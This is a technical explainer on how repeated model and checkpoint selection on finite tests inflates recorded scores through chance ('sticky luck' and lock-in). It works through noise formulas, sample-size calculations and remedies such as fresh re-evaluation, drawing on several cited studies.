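# Sticky luck in repeated model selection: how lucky checkpoints keep their place, and how to stop it

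## How a lucky checkpoint gets promoted

In repeated model selection, a developer improves a machine-learning system by keeping one current best copy, producing and testing new candidates, and replacing the current copy whenever a candidate scores higher. The copy is often a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model at some point in its training. Developers use the same procedure for prompts, training scripts and the software that surrounds a model.

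Chance affects every score on a finite test, so choosthe candidate with the highest score tends to favor one that got lucky. Statisticians have known this about single choices for decades. When selection is repeated, the lucky candidate also becomes the one that later candidates have to beat, and they are usually trained from it.

### The selection loop

*Version* is a convenient word for anything the loop can keep or discard: a checkpoint, a prompt, or the software around a model. One round goes like this:

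1. The loop holds an *incumbent*, the version currently kept, together with its score on a test.
2. A training run, or an agent that edits text or code, makes several *challengers*, usually by starting from the incumbent and changing something.
3. Each challenger takes the same finite test. The result is its *selection score*, the score that decides promotions.
4. If the best challenger's selection score is higher than the incumbent's, that challenger becomes the new incumbent. This replacement is a *promotion*. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
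5. The next challengers start from whichever version now holds the place.

Published loops differ a good deal in what a challenger inherits. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) describes "autoresearch", in which an AI agent changes some code, tests the result, and keeps the change only if the score improves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model was given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four rewrites; the weights never changed. The loop in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) is closer to ordinary model development. Its agents alter a training script and use it to train a new model, so each challenger inherits the script but has its own weights.

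None of these quite matches the case of a checkpoint trained further from an earlier checkpoint's weights. The statistics of a single round still apply, because they don't depend on what a version consists of. The size of the effect does depend on this, so any figure taken from the prompt experiments is an inference when applied to trained checkpoints.

### Names for the error

A checkpoint's true performance is the score it would average over an unlimited supply of test items and repeated runs. Its selection score differs from that for two reasons. *Run noise* is the variation between runs of the same checkpoint on the same items, for instance because the model samples its answers at random. *Item error* arises because the chosen items happen to be easier or harder for that checkpoint than typical items. A checkpoint may correctly answer a few more questions on a 400-question test than it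 would on a typical set of 400, and rerunning the same test won't remove that advantage.

*Inflation* is the selection score minus true performance. We can't observe true performance, so we estimate inflation with a *held-out score*, which is a score on items that never influenced any proposal or promotion.

*Sticky luck* is the part of a promoted version's favourable error that remains in later comparisons. The *ratchet* is the process by which the loop keeps favourable errors and discards unfavourable ones, so that the selection score rises more than true performance does. *Lock-in* occurs when an incumbent with an inflated score blocks challengers that are actually as good or better. One common countermeasure is *fresh re-evaluation*, which means testing the incumbent again before each comparison, with new run noise, new items or both. Another is to use *evaluation tiers*, which are separate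 tests that a version must pass before promotion.

"Sticky luck" and "ratchet" are descriptive labels, and a literature search for them will not find much. Researchers write instead about the winner's curse, in which the selected winner's score is on average too high, and regression to the mean, in which an extreme result tends to be less extreme on a second measurement. Decision analysts call the same problem the "optimizer's curse". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces that term to Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which studied decision makers ranking alternatives by estimated value. Smith and Winkler pointed out that even estimates that are right on average lead to disappointment when somebody picks the highest of them. Hu and Tang use the terms "incumbent inflation" and "lock-in", and describe lock-in as a possible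 mechanism. Gao and colleagues use "champion pollution" for a chance promotion that corrupts every later comparison.

### Four equal challengers and a 400-item test

On a test of 400 items, each marked pass or fail, a version with a true accuracy of 50% is expected to pass 200. If the outcomes on different items are independent, the standard error of its score (the typical distance from its true accuracy) is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 400, which is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. This is equivalent to ten items, so a score of 47.5% or 52.5% would not be surprising.

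Suppose four challengers take the test, all with a true accuracy of exactly 50% and with independent errors. The developer picks the one with the highest score, which is below 50% only if all four score below 50%. That happens about one time in sixteen. The highest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is 1.03 on average. Since the standard error of each score is 2.5 points, the winner's expected selection score is 1.03 × 2.5, or about 2.6 points, above its true accuracy. On average, the developer therefore logs about 52.6% for a version whose true accuracy is 50%.

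More challengers make this worse, though slowly. With sixteen challengers, the expected maximum is 1.77 standard errors, or 4.4 points on the same test. A smaller test has a larger effect, since the standard error at 50% accuracy is 8.3 points with 36 items. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a case in which the ranking of trained models on a 36-sample evaluation changed when the sample grew to 500.

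The top challenger still has to beat the incumbent, but that is a weak filter. Suppose the incumbent also has a true accuracy of 50% and has taken the test once, without any earlier selection. The incumbent and the four challengers then have equal chances of the top score, so, ignoring ties, a challenger wins four times in five. Zanolini and Le point out that with only one challenger, a check that uses one run per side, independent normal noise and no safety margin accepts an equally good challenger half the time. They also tried the check on real training runs of one small model. The "improvement" was a renamed variable, which cannot affect what a model learns, and the check accepted it 8 times in 20.

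Very small tests produce ties, which slightly lower the rate at which changes with no effect get promoted. An appendix to *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for science agents that revise themselves, calculates this rate for two validation episodes with one random attempt at each. If each episode's result improves by chance with probability *p* and worsens with the same probability, a rule that accepts any net gain promotes a change with no effect with probability 2*p* − 3*p*². For *p* = 0.25, that is 31%.

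When a checkpoint is promoted, its score is inflated by more than 2.6 points on average. That figure covers all rounds, including those in which the winner scored below the incumbent and was not promoted. In rounds that end in a promotion, the winner is the highest-scoring of five equally good versions, and its average luck is 1.16 standard errors, or 2.9 points. The incumbent it replaces was unlucky by 0.7 points on average. The logged gain therefore averages about 3.6 points, although the real gain is zero.

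### The formula for one round

Real challengers are rarely all equal, and some of the spread in their scores reflects real differences. Hu and Tang give the general result as their Proposition 1. The winner's measured gain over the incumbent exceeds its true gain, on average, by

**(1 − h²) × σ × κ(K) + E[c]**

*K* is the number of challengers. κ(*K*) is the expected maximum of *K* independent standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen, as above. σ is the standard deviation of the challengers' measured scores around their common average. Its square is σ² = *s*² + *e*², where *s* is the spread of the challengers' true scores and *e* is the spread of the measurement error specific to each challenger. The ratio *h*² = *s*²/σ² is the reliable share of the variance, and 1 − *h*² is the unreliable share. The last term, E[*c*], is the average of an error *c* that all challengers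 share because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. It is zero on a fresh test set.

The proof starts with the lead of the best of *K* normal scores over the average challenger, which is σ × κ(*K*). If true effects and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, as the model assumes, the best estimate of any challenger's real lead is its measured lead times *h*². The rest of the measured lead is luck, which is the formula's first term. Breeders have used the same arithmetic since the 1930s to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

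For the 400-item test with four challengers and *e* = 2.5 points, the formula gives these values:

| True spread *s* (points) | Unreliable share 1 − *h*² | Winner's expected overstatement (points) | Winner's real lead over the average challenger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 86% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.2 | 4.6 |

As the true differences between challengers grow, the overstatement in the winner's score falls rather slowly, but the winner's real lead grows quickly. At a true spread of 1 point, the loop selects mostly for luck. At 5 points, picking the top score is a good way to find a better version, and the error in that score mainly affects record-keeping.

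Smith and Winkler's simulation shows the same pattern with three alternatives. When the alternatives are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations, because choosing correctly does not remove the error from the score. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, which replaced faulty numbers in the original article, including a 0.22 that should have been 0.54.

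The 2.6-point figure in the running example assumes that the challengers' errors are independent, which is too pessimistic for close relatives. Two unrelated versions with 50% accuracy disagree on half the items, but in Hu and Tang's runs, rewrites of one instruction changed the result on only about 3 to 20% of items. Items on which all versions agree cannot separate them, and the rewrites shared roughly half of the remaining error variance in the comparison with the incumbent. On 400 items, those figures imply an overstatement of about 0.6 to 1.6 points for four equally good challengers. The range may be different for checkpoints. Disagreement may be very small between checkpoints a few hundred training steps apart and large between training runs from different seeds, so a developer has to measure it on the test in question.

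Proposition 1 covers the best-scoring challenger whether or not it beat the incumbent. As in the five-version case, looking only at promotions increases the bias, and the increase is largest when the typical challenger is harmful. Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single challenger that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the comparison. Its measured gain is right on average, but about 16% of such challengers are accepted, and their measured gains are on average 1.53 standard errors too high. A real loss of one standard error is therefore recorded, on average, as a gain of about half a standard error.

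This happens in practice. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites in their experiments improved on the incumbent. *Regimes* (2026), a report on a self-improving agent loop, describes the same situation in a run that started at a score of 0.88 and so had little left to gain. The loop promoted five changes in a row. The middle ones were real improvements, but *Regimes* calls the last two "coin-flips", and the run ended only 0.01 above its starting score.

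### How well the formula fits

Hu and Tang checked the reliable share *h*² by scoring every rewrite on 600 held-out items, using some items as a simulated selection test and treating scores on the rest as the true scores. Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 items, the predicted ratio of real lead to measured lead differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. Replacing the assumed normal distribution of effects with the actual one reduced this error to 0.034. The normal assumption makes scores look too reliable when a few challengers are catastrophically bad, which could plausibly happen in training too. With 16-item tests, the winner's real lead over its fellow challengers was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

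That check took its inputs from the same data it was predicting. A harder check used 72 promotions from the first round of ordinary loops, took the expected effects from a separate pilot, and adjusted the calculation for acceptance. The average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 items it was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 items it was 0.1 against 1.3. The errors were much larger for single settings (on one task, 12.9 points observed against 7.0 predicted), so the formula estimates the average overstatement fairly well but is a poor basis for correcting a particular promotion. These results all concern prompts around frozen models, and none of these studies ran a comparable check on trained checkpoints.

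The 72 promotions had to come from the first round because the formula requires E[*c*] to be zero, which may no longer hold after a promotion on a test that the loop will reuse. Suppose the winner of the four equal challengers has been promoted with a recorded score of 52.6% and a true accuracy of 50%. If the loop compares new challengers with that recorded score, each starts 2.6 points behind. If they descend from the winner and answer the same 400 items similarly, they may inherit some of its luck, which would narrow the gap. Proposition 1 does not cover what happens to the 2.6 points in the second round or later.

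## Measuring the noise in a checkpoint's score

How long a promoted checkpoint keeps its luck depends on how much of it is run noise and how much is item error, which lasts for as long as the loop uses the same items. A single score doesn't show the split, so a developer needs extra measurements:

1. Run one checkpoint several times on the same items, with a new random seed each time. The spread of its scores is the run noise.
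2. Test that checkpoint on several disjoint sets of items from the same source. Any spread beyond the run noise is item error.
3. Test a series of neighbouring checkpoints from one training run on the same items. Their scores also vary because the weights change between training steps.

### Run noise and item error

Suppose a checkpoint passes item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and takes a test of *n* items *m* times. With unlimited reruns, its score would settle at the average *p*ᵢ of the chosen items. That average still differs from the checkpoint's true accuracy, because the test holds only *n* items, and the variance of this difference is Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n*. On top of it comes the randomness of the runs. One attempt at item *i* has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the score averages *nm* such attempts. Adding the two parts gives

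**Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/n + [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(nm)**

The number of runs, *m*, appears only in the second part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split and calls the parts data noise and prediction noise.

Suppose a checkpoint always passes a quarter of the items on a 400-item test, always fails another quarter, and passes each of the remaining items half the time. Both Var(*p*ᵢ) and the mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) are then 0.125. One run has a standard error of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points. Averaging four runs reduces it to 2.0 points and averaging sixteen reduces it to 1.8, but more runs cannot bring it below 1.77. If the developer used the 6,400 attempts from those sixteen runs on 6,400 different items instead, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

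With a single run, run noise and item error always add up to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the average accuracy. The usual error bar therefore gives the right total, but doesn't show how much of it reruns would remove. This also explains why lowering the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, is a poor way to get a better estimate. Scores repeat more closely, but each *p*ᵢ moves towards 0 or 1, which turns run noise into item error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

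A developer can estimate both parts from the repeated runs in step 1. For each item, the developer multiplies the observed pass rate by one minus itself, then by *m*/(*m* − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. The average of these products over items estimates the mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Subtracting 1/*m* of that average from the variance of the observed pass rates across items gives an estimate of Var(*p*ᵢ).

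Step 2 is still needed because the formula assumes that items are independent draws. Ten questions about one passage, or ten variants of one coding task, are not independent, so the real error is larger than the formula gives. Scores on disjoint sets reflect this larger error if all the items from a passage or task family are in the same set. Many small sets work better than a few large ones, because a standard deviation computed from four scores is typically off by about 40%, and one computed from twenty by about 16%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also gives a formula for clustered items like these. Underestimated error may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small.

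### What cancels between two checkpoints

An easy set of questions gives the incumbent no advantage if every challenger answers the same questions. Let *q*ᵢ be the challenger's pass rate on item *i*. A paired comparison takes the difference in scores item by item, so the choice of items contributes Var(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)/*n* to the variance of the measured gap. An item that is easy for both versions raises both scores equally, so its effect cancels, leaving only the item error specific to one version.

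Suppose the incumbent is the checkpoint from the example, and a challenger has the same pass rates on 90% of all possible items. On another 5% the incumbent always passes and the challenger always fails, and on the last 5% the reverse is true, so the two are equally good overall. A 400-item test would contain 20 items of each kind on average, but it may well contain 23 that favor the incumbent and 17 that favor the challenger. The incumbent would then lead by 1.5 points on average, and rerunning the same test would not remove that lead. The error from the choice of items has a standard deviation of √(0.10/400), or 1.6 points.

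This version-specific part is the only part of item error that can become sticky luck. Run noise can too, but only if the loop reuses the incumbent's old score instead of evaluating the incumbent again.

Pairing doesn't reduce run noise, because the two checkpoints' random answers are independent. With one run each, the gap between these two checkpoints has a standard error of 3.0 points on shared items and 3.5 points on separate ones. With sixteen runs each, the standard errors are 1.7 and 2.6 points. Pairing helps most after repeated runs have averaged out the run noise.

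### How many items a comparison needs

A small test can overstate a checkpoint's score. Verma used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, and at first compared its checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint reached peak scores of 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, which were drops of about 11 and 7 points.

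The 95% band around a score near 50% on 36 questions is about plus or minus 16 points, so a drop of this size is not unusual. On TriviaQA, the drop is the difference between 24 and 20 right answers out of 36. On a test this small, picking the best of four equally good checkpoints with independent errors would by itself inflate the winning score by about 8.6 points. Some nearby checkpoints changed places on the larger test, but the training variant that had looked best stayed best.

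The same checkpoint averaged 30.8% in the first evaluation and 23.1% in a later one, both with 500 questions per dataset. Item error probably doesn't explain the drop, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is less than 3 points even for one dataset, and these averages cover several. Verma suspects a difference in the data split, the tool description, the answer extraction, the checkpoint directory or the state of the search system, but has not determined which. When scores from step 2 differ by much more than expected from the formula, the testing procedure is the first thing to check.

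Verma recommends 500 items for choosing checkpoints because the band around one score, 4.4 points either way, is narrower than a 5-point gap. But the band around the difference between two scores from separate 500-item samples is 6.2 points either way. The recommendation works only when the checkpoints are tested on the same items and their results differ on few of them.

A standard calculation gives the number of items a comparison needs:

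**items needed ≈ 7.85 × V / Δ²**

Δ is the true gap and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single item. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For checkpoints that differ as in the example above, the numbers are roughly these:

| Design | *V* | 5-point gap | 3.4-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items, one run each | 0.50 | 1,600 | 3,400 | 9,800 |
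| Same items, one run each | 0.35 | 1,100 | 2,400 | 6,900 |
| Same items, 16 runs each | 0.12 | 360 | 790 | 2,300 |

The last row has the fewest items but requires by far the most computing. Detecting a 3.4-point gap takes over 12,000 attempts per version with 16 runs, but only 2,400 with one run. Repeated runs make sense when good items are scarce, as they often are for agent tasks. Otherwise, it is better to add new items.

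### Variation between training steps

Neighbouring checkpoints also score differently because each training step changes the weights, and some steps happen to help more than others. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation across 30 benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the science benchmark ARC Challenge varied within a range of 1.7 points. If the scores are roughly symmetrical around their average, the highest is about 0.85 points above it, and a developer who keeps that checkpoint records those 0.85 points as progress.

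The group also trained 20 such models, ten with different random starting weights and ten with different orders of the training data. Benchmarks with a large spread in scores across the final checkpoints mostly had a large spread across separately trained models too. The spread of the final checkpoints explained 82% of the differences between benchmarks in starting-weight noise and 86% in data-order noise. It can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks without extra training. But the two spreads can differ in size, so separate training runs are still needed to measure how much a whole recipe varies.

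Item statistics alone would miss some of this noise. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on some benchmarks, including the yes/no question set BoolQ, had little statistical error but varied widely between checkpoints.

They call all this variation noise, but part of it may be useful to a promotion loop. A checkpoint whose true performance is a point higher than its neighbours' is a better one to deploy. To estimate how much of the variation is real, a developer can split the test items into two halves, score the whole series of checkpoints on both, and remove the general upward trend. Only real differences between checkpoints should appear in both halves, so the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates *s*², the variance of the true scores in Hu and Tang's formula. The estimate will be rough with fewer than a few dozen checkpoints. Even a real advantage may fade when training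 continues from that checkpoint, since further steps change the weights.

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) instead try to remove the variation between steps by averaging the weights of the last *N* checkpoints and testing the merged model. If the random parts of the weights are independent across checkpoints, merging divides their variance by *N*. If their average correlation is ρ, the share of the variance that remains is [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*. Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints billions of training tokens apart and argue that ρ is then close to zero. We can't assume this for a loop that saves every few hundred steps. If ρ were 0.5, merging five checkpoints would remove only 40% of the variance. The formula describes noise in the weights, so the effect on a test score still has to be measured.

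Averaging the scores of recent checkpoints is simpler than merging their weights and requires no new model. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. Averaging checkpoint scores raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average over all 30 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues object that averaged scores lag behind when a model is improving quickly. In their experiments, the merged model scored above the average of the checkpoints it combined, and sometimes above the best of them. Because the merged model differs from each of those checkpoints, a developer who promotes a model based on the merged model's score should keep the merged weights, not the latest checkpoint.

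### Scores with less noise

Some of the noise comes from marking each item pass or fail. Heineman and colleagues replaced these marks with bits per byte, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. This raised the ratio of the spread between different models to the spread between neighbouring checkpoints from 2.0 to 41.8 on the coding benchmark MBPP, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The ratio is useful because, across benchmarks, it explained 63% of the variation in how reliably small models predicted the ranking of large ones. But assigning high probability to a reference answer is a different skill from producing a correct one, so a developer should check that bits per byte ranks checkpoints as the real task does before using it to decide promotions.

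*MaP* combines merging with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds. Wang and colleagues measured stability by Kendall's rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its score, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before it. For their largest model, the correlation averaged over four mathematics and coding benchmarks was 0.65 with the ordinary score, 0.73 with merging, 0.72 with Pass@16 and 0.81 with both. Some of the gain from merging probably arises because consecutive merged models share most of their checkpoints. The correlation is also a good measure of stability only if true performance rises throughout training.

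The second experiment doesn't depend on smooth curves. It pretrained 12 small models with different learning-rate schedules, gave them all the same fine-tuning, and counted how many of the 66 pairs changed order. With one answer per question, half the pairs did, so the earlier ranking predicted the later one no better than chance. With Pass@16, 23% did. Twelve models are a small sample, and the effect depends on the kind of test. On the multiple-choice benchmark CMMLU, where repeated guessing eventually finds the right option, the correlation with training order fell from 0.91 for a single answer to 0.30 for Pass@4.

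Pass@k doesn't reduce run noise on every item, either. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate variance that is much smaller than that of a single attempt, but the approximation holds for many attempts per item, and they made only 16 for Pass@16. An item's result is then whether any of the 16 attempts passed. For an item that the model solves 5% of the time, this result has about five times the variance of a single attempt, and Pass@16 has the lower variance only when the pass rate is above roughly one in eight. Pass@k can also fall while first-attempt accuracy rises. Verma found that reinforcement learning raised a model's first-attempt accuracy by about two points while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. A loop that promotes checkpoints based on Pass@k could therefore reject one that serves users better.

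### Noise between whole runs

Comparing two training recipes involves another source of variation, because each run of a recipe produces a different final version. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for agents whose weights stay frozen while a language model repeatedly rewrites their prompts, notes or software. They completed 1,030 evolution runs with seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, and tested each final version 8 or 16 times.

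When one final version was tested repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on the fourth, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The standard deviation of true quality across final versions from separate runs of one method ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. Across nine papers on such methods, the median reported lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none of the papers gave a variance estimate for these results.

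The sample-size formula also gives the number of complete runs per method needed to detect a 3.4-point lead, if *V* is twice the sum of the two variances. Zeng and colleagues calculated it for one test of each final version, and for so many tests that the evaluation noise averages out:

| Benchmark | Runs per method, one test each | Runs per method, many tests each |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 |
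| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the noise comes from testing, and repeating a test takes much less compute than repeating an evolution run. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, nine full runs are needed even if testing adds no noise. Verma's calculation for reinforcement learning uses the same formula. If training runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99. The calculation needs the standard deviation between training runs, not the spread between neighbouring checkpoints or the error bar of a single test.

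Promotion within a loop is less demanding because it compares particular versions, not the methods that made them. So differences between evolution runs don't matter, but run noise and version-specific item error still do. When Zeng and colleagues compared agent skills (written instructions for an agent) on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks, with one attempt per task, the higher score identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time.

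The study measured only run noise, because every repeated test used the same items. Terminal-Bench had 53 test tasks, and one unmodified agent passed 72.4% of them. If those tasks behave like independent draws from a larger supply, the total standard error of one test is 6.1 points. Repeated tests of versions built on the same model varied by about 3 to 4.5 points, so subtracting the variances leaves roughly 4 to 5 points of item error. Much of that error would cancel in a comparison of two similar agents, but rerunning the same 53 tasks would not reduce the part specific to each version.

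## How luck builds up over repeated promotions

The winner of the four equal challengers was promoted with 2.6 points of luck in its score. Whether that luck carries over depends on how the loop scores the winner, now the incumbent, in the next round. Some loops keep the recorded score, luck included, and never retest the incumbent. Others compare both versions on the same 400 items every round, which preserves the incumbent's item error. A loop can also draw new items for both versions each round, so the old luck doesn't enter the next comparison.

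A short calculation is possible for each arrangement if we assume that no challenger is ever truly better than the incumbent, so all apparent progress is luck. The figures are calculated from the 400-item example, not measured in real loops. They assume one challenger per round unless stated otherwise, and ignore ties.

### Stored scores with independent errors

Suppose the loop stores the incumbent's score, and every challenger has a true accuracy of 50% and an independent error of 2.5 points. This roughly describes a loop that trains each challenger from scratch and tests it once. After *t* challengers, the incumbent is the version with the highest of *t* + 1 scores.

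After 99 challengers, the incumbent therefore holds the best of 100 draws. The expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws is

**κ(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx**

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a draw below *x*. Cook gives this formula in a note on sorted normal samples. For 100 draws the value is 2.51, so the expected inflation is 2.51 × 2.5, or 6.3 points. The loop reports 56.3% for a version whose true accuracy is 50%.

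This takes few promotions. All *t* + 1 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the *t*-th challenger wins with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Adding these probabilities for 99 challengers gives 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 4.2 expected promotions. On average, about half of them come from the first 11 challengers.

Physicists and statisticians study the same process in the theory of records, where a record is a value higher than all earlier ones. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) describes the running maximum as a random staircase that stays flat for a while, jumps, and stays flat again. A progress chart from this loop would have the same shape, with a line that never goes down and steps that become rarer. Readers could easily take it to show a method that made quick early gains and then approached its limit.

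The flat stretches become very long. If the incumbent is the best of 100 draws, the chance that the next 100 challengers all fail is 100/200, or one half. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review of this theory, notes that the mean time until a particular later record, say the fifth, is infinite because a few very long waits dominate the average. Inflation grows slowly for the same reason. It would take about two million challengers to reach an inflation of 12.5 points, twice that of the best of 100.

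So far all the versions have been equally good, so the only damage is a false report. A better challenger, with a true accuracy of 55%, would win 92% of the time against an incumbent that has taken the test once without earlier selection, but only 32% of the time against the stored score of the best of 100. For a challenger with a true accuracy of 52%, the chance of winning falls from 71% to 6%.

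*Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) describes this same lock-in in evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make altered copies of a current best solution (the parent) and keep the best copy if it scores at least as well. If the algorithm stores a score for the parent that is too high, all the copies look worse and the search can get stuck for a long time. The paper's algorithm therefore scores the parent again in every round.

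### Inherited answers on the same items

A checkpoint trained for a few hundred more steps will answer most items the same way its parent did, so it inherits much of the parent's luck when scored on the same test.

In a simple model, each challenger keeps its parent's result on a random 80% of the items and draws a new result on the other 20%, with an equal chance of pass or fail. The true accuracy stays at 50%. About half of the new draws match the old result, so parent and child disagree on about 10% of items, within the range Hu and Tang measured for rewrites of one instruction. The results are deterministic, so rerunning the test gives the same score, and all the luck is item error.

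Suppose an incumbent passes 220 of the 400 items, which gives it an inflation of 5 points. Its child keeps 320 of those results, including 176 passes on average, and is expected to pass 40 of the 80 redrawn items. The child's expected score is therefore 216 passes, or 54%, which is an inflation of 4 points. On average, a child loses 20% of its parent's inflation.

The child's actual score varies around this expectation. Each of the 400 items changes its result with probability 10%, so the variance of the total is 400 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36, and the standard deviation is six items, or 1.5 points. If the incumbent's inflation is *I* points, the measured change is approximately normal with mean −0.2*I* and standard deviation 1.5.

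The loop keeps the child only when the change is positive. Since all versions are equally good, any accepted gain adds directly to the inflation. Its expected size per round, counting a rejection as zero, is

**1.5 × [φ(a) − a(1 − Φ(a))], where a = I/7.5**

This is 0.60 points for an incumbent without inflation, 0.16 points at an inflation of 6.5 points, and 0.03 points at 12.2. We can apply the formula round after round, starting from an incumbent that passes exactly half the items, with a small correction because some loops are luckier than others. The table compares the result with the stored-score calculation.

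| Challengers tested | Inflation, stored scores and independent errors (points) | Chance that the next challenger wins | Inflation, inherited answers (points) | Chance that the next challenger wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 14% | 2.5 | 37% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8% | 4.2 | 29% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5% | 6.5 | 20% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 2% | 9.8 | 10% |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1% | 12.2 | 5% |

Inheritance slows the build-up of luck in the first few rounds, because a child that differs from its parent on only a few items can't be much luckier. But each child keeps most of its parent's lucky results, so luck can build up a few items at a time instead of all in one draw. After 100 challengers, inflation is twice what it would be without inheritance, from about three times as many promotions. With four challengers per round, inflation in the same model is about 11 points after 20 rounds and more than 16 after 100.

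Growth slows because the expected loss rises with the inflation while the spread stays at 1.5 points. At an inflation of 7.5 points, the average child scores 1.5 points below its parent, so only an unusually lucky child can outscore it. The inflation can keep growing until the score is perfect, but each further point takes longer.

The result depends on the assumed 80/20 split. If each child redrew only 5% of the items, inflation would be lower after 20 rounds, at about 5 points, but higher after 100, at about 15. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that contemporary image classifiers are highly similar and that this lets researchers reuse a test set for longer. In the inheritance model, similarity also lowers inflation at first. Later it raises inflation, because a child that resembles its parent keeps more of the parent's luck.

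Real changes are also unlikely to fall evenly across the test. A model may change its answer repeatedly on borderline items and never on very easy or very hard ones. If the answers to half of the items never changed and parent and child still disagreed on 10% of the test, luck on the remaining items would fade twice as fast. Inflation would then be about 4 points after 20 rounds and 7 after 100. To apply the model to real checkpoints, a developer needs to know how often parent and child disagree on the actual test, and should check whether the changes keep falling on the same items.

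### Lock-in within a family of versions

Inheritance weakens lock-in for the incumbent's own descendants. A child that is truly 2 points better than its parent wins about 91% of the time if the parent's score has no inflation, 68% if it is inflated by 6.5 points, and 38% if it is inflated by 12.2 points. The child still has a reasonable chance because its score starts behind by only 20% of the parent's inflation.

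An unrelated checkpoint has to overcome the incumbent's full inflation. If the incumbent has a true accuracy of 50% and an inflation of 12.2 points, a model from a new training run with a true accuracy of 55% must score above 62.2% to replace it, which happens about once in 500 attempts. A loop that reuses its test may therefore keep refining one family of versions and reject a better model from a different run.

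Hu and Tang explain lock-in by splitting the error in a measured gain into the challenger's score error minus the incumbent's. A lucky incumbent therefore lowers every measured gain and acts like an unintended threshold. The threshold's height depends on how much of the incumbent's error the challenger shares.

Their loops rewrote prompts and reused the same test in every round, and some of the results fit this account. When the incumbent had already won on the same items, the gain from a promotion was overstated by 5.2 points on a 16-item test, compared with the 9.7 points their model gives for a fresh test. The overstatement was 1.9 points compared with 3.7 for 64 items, and 0.5 compared with 1.1 for 256. The inheritance model has the same pattern, with the average promotion adding 1.2 points of inflation at the start and about 0.8 once the incumbent's inflation has reached 6.5.

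Smaller overstatements don't prove that the loop rejected real improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang had held-out scores for every challenger, the share that beat the incumbent on the reused test fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loop was missing improvements. But nearly all of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison, so many may have been chance. The share that improved by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as low as the share that beat the incumbent on the reused test. Lock-in is therefore plausible in these loops, but the improvement lost to it could be close to zero.

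### Fresh items in every round

If both versions take a new test each round, the incumbent's expected score is its true accuracy, however it won its place. The recorded score no longer climbs, and a better challenger doesn't have to beat a score inflated by earlier luck.

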